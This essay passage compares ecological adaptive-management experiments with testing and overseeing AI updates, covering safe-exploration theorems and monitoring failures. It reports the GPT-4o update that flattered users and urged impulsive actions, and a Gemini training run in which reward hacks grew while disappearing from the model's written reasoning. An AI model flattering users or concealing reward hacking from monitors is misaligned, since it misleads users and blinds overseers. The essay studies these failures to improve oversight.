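Marklund and colleagues prove that a weaker optimizer can be both safe and useful, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Their limited agent starts from the best policies for acting without knowledge and is penalized for moving away from them. However few bits the designer can provide, some proxy and some strength of optimization give an expected result better than $V_0$. This requires only that some of these starting policies sometimes turn out better than others, so that slightly preferring the better ones brings a gain.

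Developers already limit optimization in similar ways, by keeping a trained model close to its original version or by stopping training early. But the theorem doesn't give the size of the gain or how strongly to optimize. An overseer who tried to find the right strength by raising capability until the results got worse would be running an experiment that might not be survivable.

All these results concern an objective that the designer fixes before the agent learns about the world. Marklund and colleagues expect continual updating to make the designer's task easier, because the designer can watch the agent, answer its questions and let it learn from its surroundings. They leave open whether updating can avert catastrophe, but note that designers can usually patch a failure once they have identified it. If designers discover a failure through deployment, its first occurrence has to be survivable.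 Even frequent reviews help only against damage that takes longer to unfold than the time between reviews.

### An agent that tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that giving an agent unlimited curiosity doesn't solve the problem. They call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every environment a computer could simulate, its expected reward approaches the best it could still get from its current position. For such an agent, any given event, such as its own destruction, will with probability one either happen or at some point move out of the agent's reach for good. They call the second case incapacitation, because a real-world agent that could not even destroy itself would have lost most of its power to act.

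The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the agent gives up on some sequence of actions after $n$ attempts.
2. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has seen, but in it one more attempt brings the highest reward forever.
3. The agent can't tell this environment from the real one and has to do well in both, so it must try again. No number of attempts is ever enough.
4. If each attempt has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. At $\varepsilon = 1\%$, that is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.7% after 500.

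The theorem assumes that the agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance and that nobody resets the world after a mistake. It also assumes that the real environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

An overseer who weighs what a trial would teach against its downsides avoids the theorem's conclusion, but only by giving up the guarantee of eventually finding the best policy. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 after it, but there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. Trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If an attempt at step 100 fails, the probability that the date will never come is about 99%, and another attempt isn't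 worth the lost reward. Den Boer and Zwart's seller can keep testing prices indefinitely only because no price within the seller's limits is ruinous.

### Asking before acting

If one of two untried actions leads to lasting success and the other to lasting ruin, no agent can learn which is which by experiment without risking ruin. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the agent a mentor who can show it what to do. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. A low average risk is not enough, because an agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 rounds.

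Their algorithm learns to imitate the mentor and asks for help whenever the situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action the algorithm is about to take. This relies on *local generalization*, the assumption that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If the mentor's policy also belongs to a class that is learnable when no mistake is catastrophic, the gap between the agent's and the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, and so does the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help. Without learnability, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would.

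*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents whose actions permanently change their situation and which have to earn reward as well as avoid ruin. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and its questions again become rare. This standard is demanding because it compares the path the agent took with the path the mentor would have taken, so an agent that falls into a trap can't meet it just by doing well there.

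The bound on how often the algorithm asks questions can fall extremely slowly. Halving it takes 16 times as many steps if one number describes each situation, and about 4 million times as many if ten numbers do. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, and Plaut and colleagues say it isn't ready for practical use.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an agent designed to avoid failures that nobody has thought to describe. The agent plans for the worst case among the models of the world it finds most plausible, and sometimes lets a mentor act instead. For a broad class of events, designers can make the agent cautious enough that, with probability as close to one as they like, it never causes an event that has not happened before. It still does at least as well as its mentor in the long run. The calculation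 is intractable in general, and approximations may lose the guarantee.

Adding a mentor relaxes the assumption that the overseer learns from consequences alone. In Plaut and colleagues' models, the agent learns only from the mentor and doesn't use payoffs. This works when somebody already knows what is safe. For example, a doctor can tell the company's assistant not to advise people to stop taking a medicine, so nobody has to test what would happen if it did. But no mentor yet knows how years of daily conversation with an assistant affect people.

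*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor, which brings it closer to the overseer's position. Its agent learns from results but can always choose to do nothing, which does no harm. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations, but using that policy elsewhere can cause unlimited loss. An algorithm that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss if extreme situations are common enough. A cautious algorithm acts only within a trusted region around what is familiar, and avoids places where the evidence already shows acting is harmful. Its average loss goes to zero as long as situations keep coming from the same distribution. If every situation is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can guarantee this, because doing nothing never reveals what acting would have done.

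### The price of a trial

The value of a trial has to include the options that the overseer might lose. Over ten periods, the trial at 0.8 had an expected total welfare of 109.2, compared with 100 for staying at 0.4. Suppose now that the trial period has a probability $r$ of destroying users' trust for good, whichever hypothesis is true, and that welfare is then 0 in every later period. The trial is worth running if

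$$8.4 + (1-r)\times 9 \times 11.2 > 100,$$

which means that $r$ must be below about 9.1%.

A longer future is a much weaker reason to experiment when the experiment risks ruin, because there is also more to lose. Extending the task from 10 to 100 periods raises the highest acceptable $r$ only to 10.6%, and no task length raises it above 10.7%. If ruin meant a welfare of −100 per period instead of 0, the limit would be about 1%.

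Outcomes give a poor estimate of $r$. Even 100 harmless trials would rule out only risks above about 3%, at 95% confidence.

The loss also includes progress that people would have made without the AI. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a later paper by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, measures how far an agent undoes what is good about the world. It compares the agent's expected value with two others, the value if nobody deployed an agent and the value of a world whose course is unrelated to human wishes. In a small grid world, these two values are 7.8 and 0, so an agent with an expected value of 3.9 would undo half of what is good. The starting state accounts for 4.1 of the 7.8, and improvements that people were expected to make later account for the other 3.7.

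The harm of losing options is easy to underestimate. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) analyses planners that estimate how long it will take to reach a goal. If a planner assumes that the way back from a state is as long as the way in, an irreversible outcome adds only a limited penalty to its score, however long the task is, even though the whole task is lost. Such a planner may therefore risk an irreversible outcome to save a little time. An overseer who judges a trial only by what happens during it makes a similar mistake.

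Trying a change on a few units first, then on more, limits some of these harms. Suppose the company tests a weight at one of its ten client firms and has a 5% chance of permanently ruining the service there. The expected loss is 0.05 firms. If one such failure in five spread to all ten firms, the expected loss would be

$$0.05 \times (0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 10) = 0.14.$$

If every failure spread, it would be 0.5, the same as if the company had changed the weight everywhere at once. Staging also works only if the harm appears before the next stage begins. Neither precaution helps when one unit's failure reaches all the others, as can happen when the assistant keeps training on conversations from all ten firms.

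### A beetle that left the test area

Fear of an irreversible loss limited and later stopped an experiment in the American West. In 2005 the US Department of Agriculture began releasing leaf beetles there to eat tamarisk, an invasive tree also called saltcedar. The southwestern willow flycatcher, an endangered bird, nests in tamarisk, so the department excluded New Mexico, Arizona and California from the releases, the Coeur d'Alene Press reported in 2010.

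The separation didn't last. According to slides from California's invasive plant council (Cal-IPC, 2017), county agents introduced the beetles at St. George, Utah, in 2006. Two years later, tamarisk along the Virgin River was losing its leaves, and the beetles eventually reached the flycatchers. Two conservation groups sued. In a June memo, Dowdy (2010), who directed the department's biological control programmes, announced the end of the programme in 13 states because of concerns about the bird's habitat.

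The decision also suspended research permits. Dudley, an ecologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, dismantled part of a research project that had run for more than a decade, High Country News reported. CBS News noted that nobody yet knew exactly how the programme had affected the number of flycatchers. Scientists expected the beetles to keep spreading. The department could end its releases and the research, but it could not end the treatment, because the beetles were already in the wild. The suspension therefore made the harm harder to study.

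Refusing further releases may still have been right, since each one could have brought beetles to more nesting sites. The weak point was the boundary, which depended on people outside the programme not moving the insects. USDA APHIS's *Moving Tamarisk Leaf Beetles* still urges landowners not to move them. A developer who tests an AI system by publishing it for others to copy and run depends on outsiders in the same way, and cannot recall the copies after stopping the trial.

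## Field trials, live AI updates and the failures of monitoring

A few agencies have changed how they manage large natural systems partly to learn from the change. Three of the best-known experiments took place on a fishing ground off north-western Australia, on the Great Barrier Reef and below a dam on the Colorado River.

### Trawlers on the North West Shelf

The mix of fish on Australia's tropical North West Shelf changed between the early 1960s and the early 1980s. Sainsbury (1991), in *Application of an experimental approach to management of a tropical multispecies fishery*, compares nine research surveys from those years. Total catch per hour showed no clear trend, but emperors and snappers fell from 40–60% of the catch by weight to about 10%, while the less valuable threadfin bream and lizardfish rose from about 10% to about 25%. Taiwanese boats had trawled the shelf since 1972, and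 in the early years their nets also brought up large quantities of sponges.

Simple models of three kinds could reproduce this history:

- Emperors and snappers withstood the fishing less well than the other species did.
- One group of fish had been holding back another, until trawling changed the balance.
- The nets removed the sponges and soft corals that emperors and snappers need as habitat.

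The existing records were not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because fishing patterns, equipment and the fish had all changed together. The answer mattered for policy. In 1984, Australian fishers had begun using traps, which caught emperors and snappers but hardly any bream or lizardfish. If the habitat explanation was right, keeping trawlers out might let the sponges grow back and support a larger trap fishery.

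Sainsbury calculated the expected value of an experiment before anyone ran it, and found that one lasting about 5 to 15 years was better than carrying on as before. A shorter experiment would not have distinguished the models well enough, and a longer one often lost more value than the extra certainty added. Some experimental plans also did better than immediately adopting the policy that was best under any single model.

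The experiment ran from 1986 to 1991 in three zones, mapped in *Long-term recovery of trawled marine communities* (Keesing, Althaus and colleagues, 2021). Trawlers kept working in one zone, and managers closed the other two at different times. A good year for fish should raise numbers in all three, whereas an effect of closure should begin in each zone when that zone closes. Emperors and snappers increased after the closures and declined where trawling continued. Small seabed animals also came back, but large sponges had hardly recovered after five years. The results favoured the habitat explanation, although with so few zones, some other difference between them may have contributed.

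Australia excluded the foreign fleets in 1990 and soon afterwards put tight controls on trawling and trapping. In 2017 Keesing and colleagues surveyed 100 sites on the shelf. They classified the seabed by how heavily boats had trawled it in 1979–1985 and in 2005–2016, which helps to tell old damage from new. According to FRDC, Australia's fisheries research fund, the region has largely recovered from the heavy foreign trawling. The final report appeared in 2021, 30 years after the experiment ended.

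### Opening closed reefs

FRDC's *The Effects of Line Fishing on the Great Barrier Reef* is the final report of an experiment with many more units. Researchers mainly wanted to learn how much fishing with hook and line reduces coral trout, a valuable predator, and how fast the trout recover. Starting in 1995, they followed 24 reefs for about a decade, in four groups that each included some reefs long closed to fishing and some open to it. Managers opened some of the closed reefs for a year, allowed heavier fishing on open ones before closing them, and left other closed reefs alone as controls.

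Researchers who fished with hook and line usually caught coral trout at much higher rates on closed reefs than on open ones, but divers counting fish in the same period often found less difference than expected. Natural variation between reefs or light fishing on the open reefs could have hidden an effect. Hook-and-line catches may also exaggerate the effect if fish that have rarely encountered a hook bite more readily.

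Later surveys found that after 12 years of protection, closed reefs generally had more than twice the coral trout biomass of similar open reefs nearby, though this varied by region. Science in Public's *Twice the coral trout in Great Barrier Reef protected zones* reports that surveys found no clear or consistent difference in other fish or in coral cover. An overseer who tracked only the total number of species would have concluded that the closures did nothing.

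The experiment influenced policy mainly through the models built from it. The Fishing and Fisheries Research Centre extended its model of coral trout to a second species, added a simulation of individual boats, and compared strategies that interested groups had proposed. The reef now has both no-take zones and catch quotas. *Coral trout*, a page from GBRMPA, the authority that runs the marine park, describes this combination as robust to regional differences, overfishing and climate change.

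### Floods in the Grand Canyon

Glen Canyon Dam traps most of the sand that the Colorado River once carried into the Grand Canyon, and the sandbars downstream have been wearing away. Scientists proposed that a short artificial flood could lift sand from the riverbed and leave it along the banks. In spring 1996 the Bureau of Reclamation released 45,000 cubic feet of water per second from the dam for seven days.

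The sandbars grew, but much of the new sand had come from other bars upstream. The agency therefore timed its next floods, in November 2004 and March 2008, to follow storms that had washed fresh sand in from tributaries. It also shortened them to 60 hours.

The Grand Canyon experiment had no control, so researchers compared the sandbars before and after each flood. This works reasonably well for sandbars, which change within days, but much less well for fish. Young rainbow trout survived in unusually large numbers after the 2008 flood, and trout eat and compete with the humpback chub, a protected native fish. But the chub also respond to temperature. From 2003 to 2006, crews removed trout near the chub's main spawning area while drought lowered the reservoir and warmed the river. Either change could explain why the chub later did better.

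Since 2012, a standing protocol has allowed the agency to release a flood when enough sand has arrived. It did so in five autumns between 2012 and 2018, and again in April 2023. It released no flood in 2024, when it also had to deal with damage to the dam's outlet pipes and with smallmouth bass, another predator of native fish, below the dam. The experiments changed the rule for when to flood but could not settle how much sand would justify a given risk to the chub.

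### Birds outside the study area

The 1985 plan to restore a natural seasonal flow of water to the Florida Everglades is an example of an experiment that covered the wrong area. Congress had authorised tests of new water schedules in 1983, after fixed water quotas failed to reverse the decline in wading birds.

Walters and Holling explain that the birds had once nested mainly in coastal mangroves. The birds fed first in shallow marshes around the edge of the system, then moved towards the centre as the dry season went on. By the time of the plan, most nested in water storage areas in the interior. Farms and towns had drained much of the edge, which lay mostly outside the area the plan affected. Walters and Holling think that managers who had written down the rival hypotheses first might have monitored a different area and tested different changes.

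Counts of birds in the Carolinas, for example, would have helped to show whether some had simply moved. Similarly, if the company that runs the assistant follows only its current users, someone who takes bad advice and then leaves drops out of its figures. The average welfare of the remaining users can then rise because the worst-served have gone.

California's marine reserves had a more basic problem. State law required managers to evaluate the reserves adaptively, and many interested groups helped choose their sizes and locations. But in a comment in Sustainable Fisheries UW's *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, Walters sees little commitment to the monitoring needed to find out which reserves, if any, were doing good. Without those data, even well-chosen open and closed areas only regulate where people may fish.

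### How long a small effect takes to show

An experiment with controls, the right boundaries and complete data can still be too small. Its *statistical power* is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

Take Walters and Holling's ten fishery units again. The usual policy yields 1.0 per unit each year. Suppose the new policy really yields 1.2, and that each result varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 0.5. The manager treats five units, leaves five alone, and accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the manager needs this many results in each group:

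$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 0.25}{0.04} = 98.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\delta$ is the improvement. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. At five results a year, the trial takes about 20 years.

| Years of trial | Results per group | Chance of detecting the improvement |
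|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10% |
| 5 | 25 | 29% |
| 10 | 50 | 52% |
| 20 | 100 | 81% |

If there were a 20% improvement, a manager who stopped after five years would still report "no significant effect" about seven times in ten.

Slow responses are harder to detect. If the improvement built up steadily, from 0.02 in the first year to 0.2 in the tenth, the chance of detecting it from ten years of data would fall from 52% to about 20%. Large sponges on the North West Shelf responded this slowly. A manager could wait and compare only the later years, but would then have to keep the treatment and the controls in place without results to justify them.

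The manager's task is much easier if it is only to choose between Walters and Holling's two hypotheses, under which the new policy yields either 0.5 or 1.2. A single year's average from five treated units would fall on the correct side of the midpoint 94% of the time. The choice is easy because the manager has already ruled out, by assumption, every other value, such as 0.9 or 1.0. If one of those is the true value, the manager will still end up choosing one of the two hypotheses after the quick trial.

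An AI company has far more data, but not enough for every question. To detect a rise in approval from 50% to 52%, with the same error rates, it needs just under 10,000 users in each group. If a serious harm happens to 1 user in 10,000 and an update doubles that rate, the company needs about 235,000 users in each group to detect the change, and it must be able to recognise the harm when it occurs. A live test can therefore measure approval very precisely and still have almost no chance of detecting an increase in a rare harm.

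### Acting on a bad count

Measurement error also affects decisions when nobody is running an experiment. Memarzadeh and Boettiger (2018), in *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management*, study a manager who sets a fishing quota each year from an imperfect count, $y_t = \xi_t x_t$, where $x_t$ is the true stock and $\xi_t$ is a random error that averages 1.

One standard rule is to leave a fixed number of fish in the water and catch the rest. Suppose the target and the true stock are both 50, so the right catch is zero. The count is equally likely to be 30% too low or 30% too high. At a count of 35, the manager closes the fishery, which leaves 50 fish. At a count of 65, the manager allows a catch of 15, which leaves 35. The counts average 50, but the remaining stock averages 42.5, because the manager can allow a larger catch when the count is high but can't put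 fish back when it is low.

Reed proved in 1979 that random variation in the growth of a fish stock does not change the best number of fish to leave. Economists later added measurement error and reached the strange conclusion that managers should catch more when they are less certain. Memarzadeh and Boettiger trace this to simplifying assumptions. Some models, for instance, moved the random growth to just before the quota decision, which looks like measurement error but still gives the manager a perfect count every year, so uncertainty never builds up.

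Their alternative, a *partially observed Markov decision process*, tracks the probability of each possible stock size and uses those probabilities to plan the catch. In the small example, a manager with good reason to expect about 50 fish might give that expectation and the new count of 65 equal weight. The estimate would then be 57.5, and the catch would be 7.5 instead of 15. The full method also takes future counts into account.

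Memarzadeh and Boettiger tested the methods on simulated fisheries and historical catch data. Under moderate measurement error, neither the standard optimal rule nor a cautious one, which cut quotas to 80% of the level for maximum sustainable yield, prevented stocks from collapsing. Their method avoided this overfishing and brought higher economic returns. In the simulations, every method used the correct model of how the stock grows, so the collapses came from how managers used the fish counts.

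A similar bias affects an overseer who tests several updates and releases the one with the best result. If ten updates all have no effect and the measurements have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best will appear to gain about 1.5 points on average. The overseer should expect part of any winning margin to vanish after release, and not take that drop as evidence that users have changed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

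OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT shows that a live test can mislead even with controls and plenty of data. The company released an update to its GPT-4o model on 24–25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

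The company had three kinds of evidence before the release. In an A/B test, some users get the new version and others the old one.

| Check | What OpenAI found | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests of behaviour | Generally good results | None of the release tests tracked flattery |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | Approval could reflect flattery as well as help |
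| Expert testers | Some thought it "felt" slightly off | Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for flattery |

OpenAI gave the numbers more weight than the testers' unease. A calculation with invented figures suggests why this was a mistake. Suppose there was a 70% chance that the update was good for users and a 30% chance that it merely flattered them. If a good update had a 90% chance of a good A/B result and a flattering one had an 80% chance, a good result would raise the probability that the update was good only from 70% to 72%. If testers would feel uneasy about 10% of good updates and 50% of flattering ones, their unease would then lower that probability to 34%. The unease deserves more weight because it is much more likely with a flattering update than with a good one, while a good A/B result is likely with both. A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely,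 but it would not have helped determine which kind of update this was.

The test was also poorly suited to catching harm that developed slowly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, a user may enjoy a compliment and then make a bad decision because of it a month later.

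OpenAI watched early use of the update for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI removed all the changes together, the rollback confirmed that the update as a whole was at fault but did not show how much each change had contributed.

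The company promised to add tests for flattery to its release process and to block releases over behavioural problems, even when A/B results look good. It also planned an early trial with volunteers and said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This last change addresses the timing of the feedback but only part of the underlying problem, because people can stay satisfied for years with an assistant that tells them what they want to hear.

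### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can check it for signs of reward hacking. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in this reasoning. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

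Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

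If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became about 126 by the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

Hacking increased, but an overseer who counted only the mentioned hacks would have reported a fall of about 10%, and one who counted suspicious words would have reported a fall of 61%.

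In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline. But this compares only two runs, and the 26% comes from indirect signs of hacking, so the exact sizes may not carry over to other models. An overseer should still expect a model to mention something less often whenever training rewards it for leaving that thing out of its reasoning.

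### Which failures are peculiar to AI

Several of these failures resemble those in fishery management. OpenAI had vast amounts of data but, like California, had not arranged to collect the measurement it most needed. Its test ended before slower effects could appear, just as a five-year trial is too short to show effects on large sponges. OpenAI also combined several changes in one update, which made their effects hard to separate, as happened in the Grand Canyon when trout removal coincided with warmer water.

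OpenAI judged the model partly by the same kind of rating that it had rewarded in training, as Meta did with heart reactions. This use of a measurement in training has no close equivalent in fish surveys, because counting emperors from a research vessel does not teach the fish to gather in its path.

The people who catch the fish are a closer match to an AI. The Taiwanese trawlers' logbooks recorded only the fish the crews kept, and Sainsbury had no information on what they threw back, so a crew could change its recorded catch without changing what its nets killed. Scientists could check the logbooks against research surveys, which the crews did not control. An AI's overseer needs a similar measurement that is never used in the AI's reward, and Google's accident shows that keeping it separate takes deliberate effort. OpenAI's new tests for flattery will lose some of their value if the company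 starts training its models to pass them.

AI developers also have advantages that ecologists lack. A company can give an old and a new model exactly the same questions, and it can restore the old model within a day. Ecologists cannot restore the fish community of 1962 to see how it would have developed without trawling. But restoring the old model does not undo the advice the new one has already given, and releasing an update to everyone leaves no comparison group. The fault in GPT-4o was obvious enough for OpenAI to notice within days anyway. To find a subtler fault, a company could keep a small random group of users on the previous version for several months, much as the managers of the North West Shelf left one zone open to trawlers.

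## Why institutions seldom run the experiments

The trials on the North West Shelf and the Great Barrier Reef were unusual because somebody actually ran them. By 2007, people had tried to apply adaptive management in more than 100 cases, from restoring endangered desert fish to protecting the Great Barrier Reef. Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, counts most of these attempts as failures because no experimental programme ever began. In the handful of cases where one did, the monitoring had serious problems. He traces most of the failures to three causes:

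- Agencies lacked the resources for the extra monitoring that a large experiment needs.
- Decision-makers were unwilling to admit that they were uncertain.
- Nobody was willing to do the hard work of planning and running a complicated new programme.

### What the count covers

The figure of 100 is round, and the paper's abstract does not explain how it was reached. *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (Walters, 1997) has an earlier tally that is easier to interpret. It covers 25 planning exercises that Walters took part in over 20 years. Seven led to fairly large experiments, but only two of those had adequate controls and replication. In two other exercises, the planners could not find a practical experiment. The remaining 16 either ended with no visible product or never got past refining their models.

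One scientist's projects on rivers and coasts are not a random sample, and his standard for success is strict. The American duck programme might also count as a failure under it, because the programme has updated its models for three decades without deliberate probing.

Later reviews are only slightly more positive. *Adaptive management of biological systems* (2013) found that researchers overused the term "adaptive management" and that most projects were short, but that a small and growing number had used the approach effectively on complex problems. Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management*, reviewed 65 papers on wildlife. Of the obstacles those papers gave evidence for, 73% were in the management process itself, including money, staff, leadership and unclear aims, 14% were in laws and institutions, and 13% were in the ecosystem.

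These percentages measure how often papers mention an obstacle, not how many programmes it stopped. The process also covers 11 of the review's 16 headings, so it would get 69% of the mentions if every heading came up equally often. The 73% is therefore weak evidence about which kind of obstacle matters most.

### Modelling instead of experimenting

In seven of Walters's 25 cases, agencies put off the experiment and kept investing in data and computer models. At one workshop, an agency representative called the models "toy models" that "real models" should eventually replace. Walters doubts that more detail would help. Models of fish populations multiply survival rates together, so errors compound. If a model overestimates each of four survival rates by 20%, it predicts about twice as many young fish as there will be. A more detailed model has more rates to estimate, and usually less data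 on each.

A small pilot study can also be a way to avoid the real experiment. When Walters and Hilborn proposed letting many more sockeye salmon spawn in the Fraser River, government biologists suggested changing the numbers at only one or a few spawning sites, which would have cost the fishing fleet much less. Walters and Hilborn objected that a pilot could not show whether a larger run would recolonise abandoned sites. They had reason to think it might, because pink salmon had returned to the upper river decades after a landslide nearly wiped them out there. A few thousand appeared in one upriver tributary in the early 1950s, and by the late 1980s several million were returning to the upper river.

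### What a manager stands to lose

Lee (1999), a social scientist and former decision-maker who had tried to use adaptive management, writes in *Appraising Adaptive Management* that it had so far been more influential as an idea than as a way of learning about ecosystems. Good scientists notice surprises and pursue them, whereas organisations reward managers for sticking to their objectives. Besides showing how fish respond, an experiment can show outsiders what the managers are doing, whether it works and whose interests it serves. The benefits of learning are uncertain and distant, while an embarrassing disclosure could come at any time. Managers are therefore tempted to avoid the risk by doing ordinary planning and calling it "adaptive management".

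Lee regards Sainsbury's work on the North West Shelf as the best example up to that time, and points out that it was easier because Sainsbury could measure success by the value of the catch. When money conflicts with environmental values, people disagree about what the best result would be. In such cases, Lee advises the opposing parties to agree first on which questions they all want answered. Otherwise, people who fear the answer can usually interfere enough to prevent a reliable one.

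*Pathology and failure in the design and implementation of adaptive management* (Allen and Gunderson, 2011) describes nine "pathologies" that can make programmes fail. Johnson and Pine accept that such critiques document the failures in detail, but argue that they generally overlook the incentives that make the failures predictable. Managers who disclose their assumptions invite criticism from interest groups and political superiors. Agencies that promote people more reliably for compliance than for candour end up with leaders who are poorly suited to learning. Avoiding an experiment is then a rational choice, and a programme can fail even when everyone involved is informed and honest.

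This account also connects Walters's three causes, because an agency that would rather not know the answer has little reason to pay for monitoring or to give an ambitious organiser any authority. But Johnson and Pine's article is a commentary based on experience, with no new data. It makes a plausible case that incentives matter but does not measure how much.

Their proposed reforms follow from the diagnosis:

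- A senior manager should sign a written explanation of why a problem suits adaptive management.
- Staff at every level should receive training in decision-making under uncertainty.
- A dedicated "decision analyst" with no policy agenda should keep scientists, interest groups and managers working on the same problem.
- Each programme should keep a record of its objectives, predictions, results and changes of course.
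- Performance reviews should reward managers who change course on good evidence.

The analyst's job is separate because researchers often do it informally and bring their own policy preferences to it. An AI company has a similar reason not to let the team that built an update judge its trial.

### A forest plan and three rivers

The Northwest Forest Plan set aside land for experiments. It began in 1994 and covers 24 million acres of federal land in three states, where people were in sharp conflict over old forests and endangered species. According to Stankey, Clark and Bormann (2005), in *Adaptive Management of Natural Resources*, about 80% of the region was in reserves, and restrictive standards governed work in the forests. In ten adaptive management areas, which made up about 6% of the land, managers had some freedom to test those standards.

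Assessments of the plan differ. Lee wrote in 1999 that the Forest Service's version of adaptive management amounted to rational planning plus trial and error, and that "adaptive" had become a buzzword there. *Adaptive Management of Forest Ecosystems* (Bormann, Haynes and Martin, 2007) finds little evidence that adaptive management has been effective in large forests, but treats this plan as an exception. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as success, since Lee was looking for experiments.

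The planners wanted to learn because they feared losing species, but the same fear made them cautious about where anyone could experiment. The adaptive areas were much smaller than the reserves, so most of the reserved land lay outside them. Managers could test rules for logging and restoration more easily than they could test the plan's biggest assumption, that large reserves would protect the species living in them.

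After decades of lawsuits and legislative fights over the Missouri River, Congress authorised a committee of federal, state, tribal and private participants to advise on the river's recovery. According to Johnson and Pine, the committee improved representation and brought in social and economic concerns. Independent scientific review built enough trust to advance recommendations for adaptive management. The difficulty was that some participants still worked outside the committee to limit what the recovery programme might do.

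A court case can have the same effect. A regional council adopted adaptive management for Columbia River salmon in 1984, but Lee reports that litigation under the Endangered Species Act diverted the effort in 1990, before the experiments had progressed very far. The law can also keep a goal in place after the facts have changed. Månsson and colleagues describe how the barnacle goose recovered under legal protection to become Europe's most abundant goose. That protection still prevents managers from setting a goal of reducing its numbers.

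### Programmes that should never have been adaptive

A missing experiment is a failure only if it would have been worth running. Doremus, in *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem*, argues that policymakers routinely require adaptive management without asking whether it makes sense. Doremus, a law professor at Berkeley, sets three conditions:

1. Managers lack information that matters to their choice.
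2. They can expect to get it soon enough to use it.
3. They can still change the decision when they have it.

The second condition is often the hardest to meet. Managers turn to adaptive management because they know very little, which is also a reason to doubt they will learn fast. Scientists expected to need at least nine years to see how changes in farming affect water quality in Chesapeake Bay. Seeing the effects could take decades in the Gulf of Mexico, which is much farther from many of the farms that pollute it.

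Even when all three conditions hold, Doremus would compare the value of learning with its cost, and have outside experts review the comparison for large or contentious programmes. The company's trial of an approval weight of 0.8 raised expected welfare over ten periods from 100 to 109.2, not counting the cost of designing the trial and following up users. By Doremus's test, the trial is worthwhile only if those costs are equivalent to less than 9.2 points of welfare.

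In *Deconstructing adaptive management*, Gregory, Ohlson and Arvai (2006) also propose criteria for when the approach is appropriate, and find that many supposed examples lack its essential features. So some of Walters's failures were probably poor candidates from the start, but this can't explain all of them. Sainsbury calculated the value of his experiment beforehand and found it worth running, and Walters himself warned against learning for its own sake. The two sides mainly disagree about what to assume about an experiment's value when nobody has calculated it.

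Doremus also worries that agencies use the label as an excuse to postpone unpopular limits, promising to adjust later. A developer who releases a doubtful update and promises to learn from its use could be doing the same.

### Seven questions for an AI developer

Johnson and Pine list seven questions that managers should answer before choosing adaptive management. Neither they nor Doremus discusses AI, but the questions apply naturally to the company that wants to revise its assistant's objective.

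1. *Does the decision-maker have the legal authority to act?* The company can change the approval weight for an assistant that it runs itself. It could not do so for copies of a model that it had published for others to run.
2. *Does the decision recur?* It does, and far more often than in a fishery. Cursor can release a new version of its coding agent every five hours.
3. *Can the people involved compromise on clear, measurable objectives?* Users, client firms and people affected by users' plans have no regular forum in which to bargain. The company can set a measurable objective alone, but it will lack the broad support that the question asks for.
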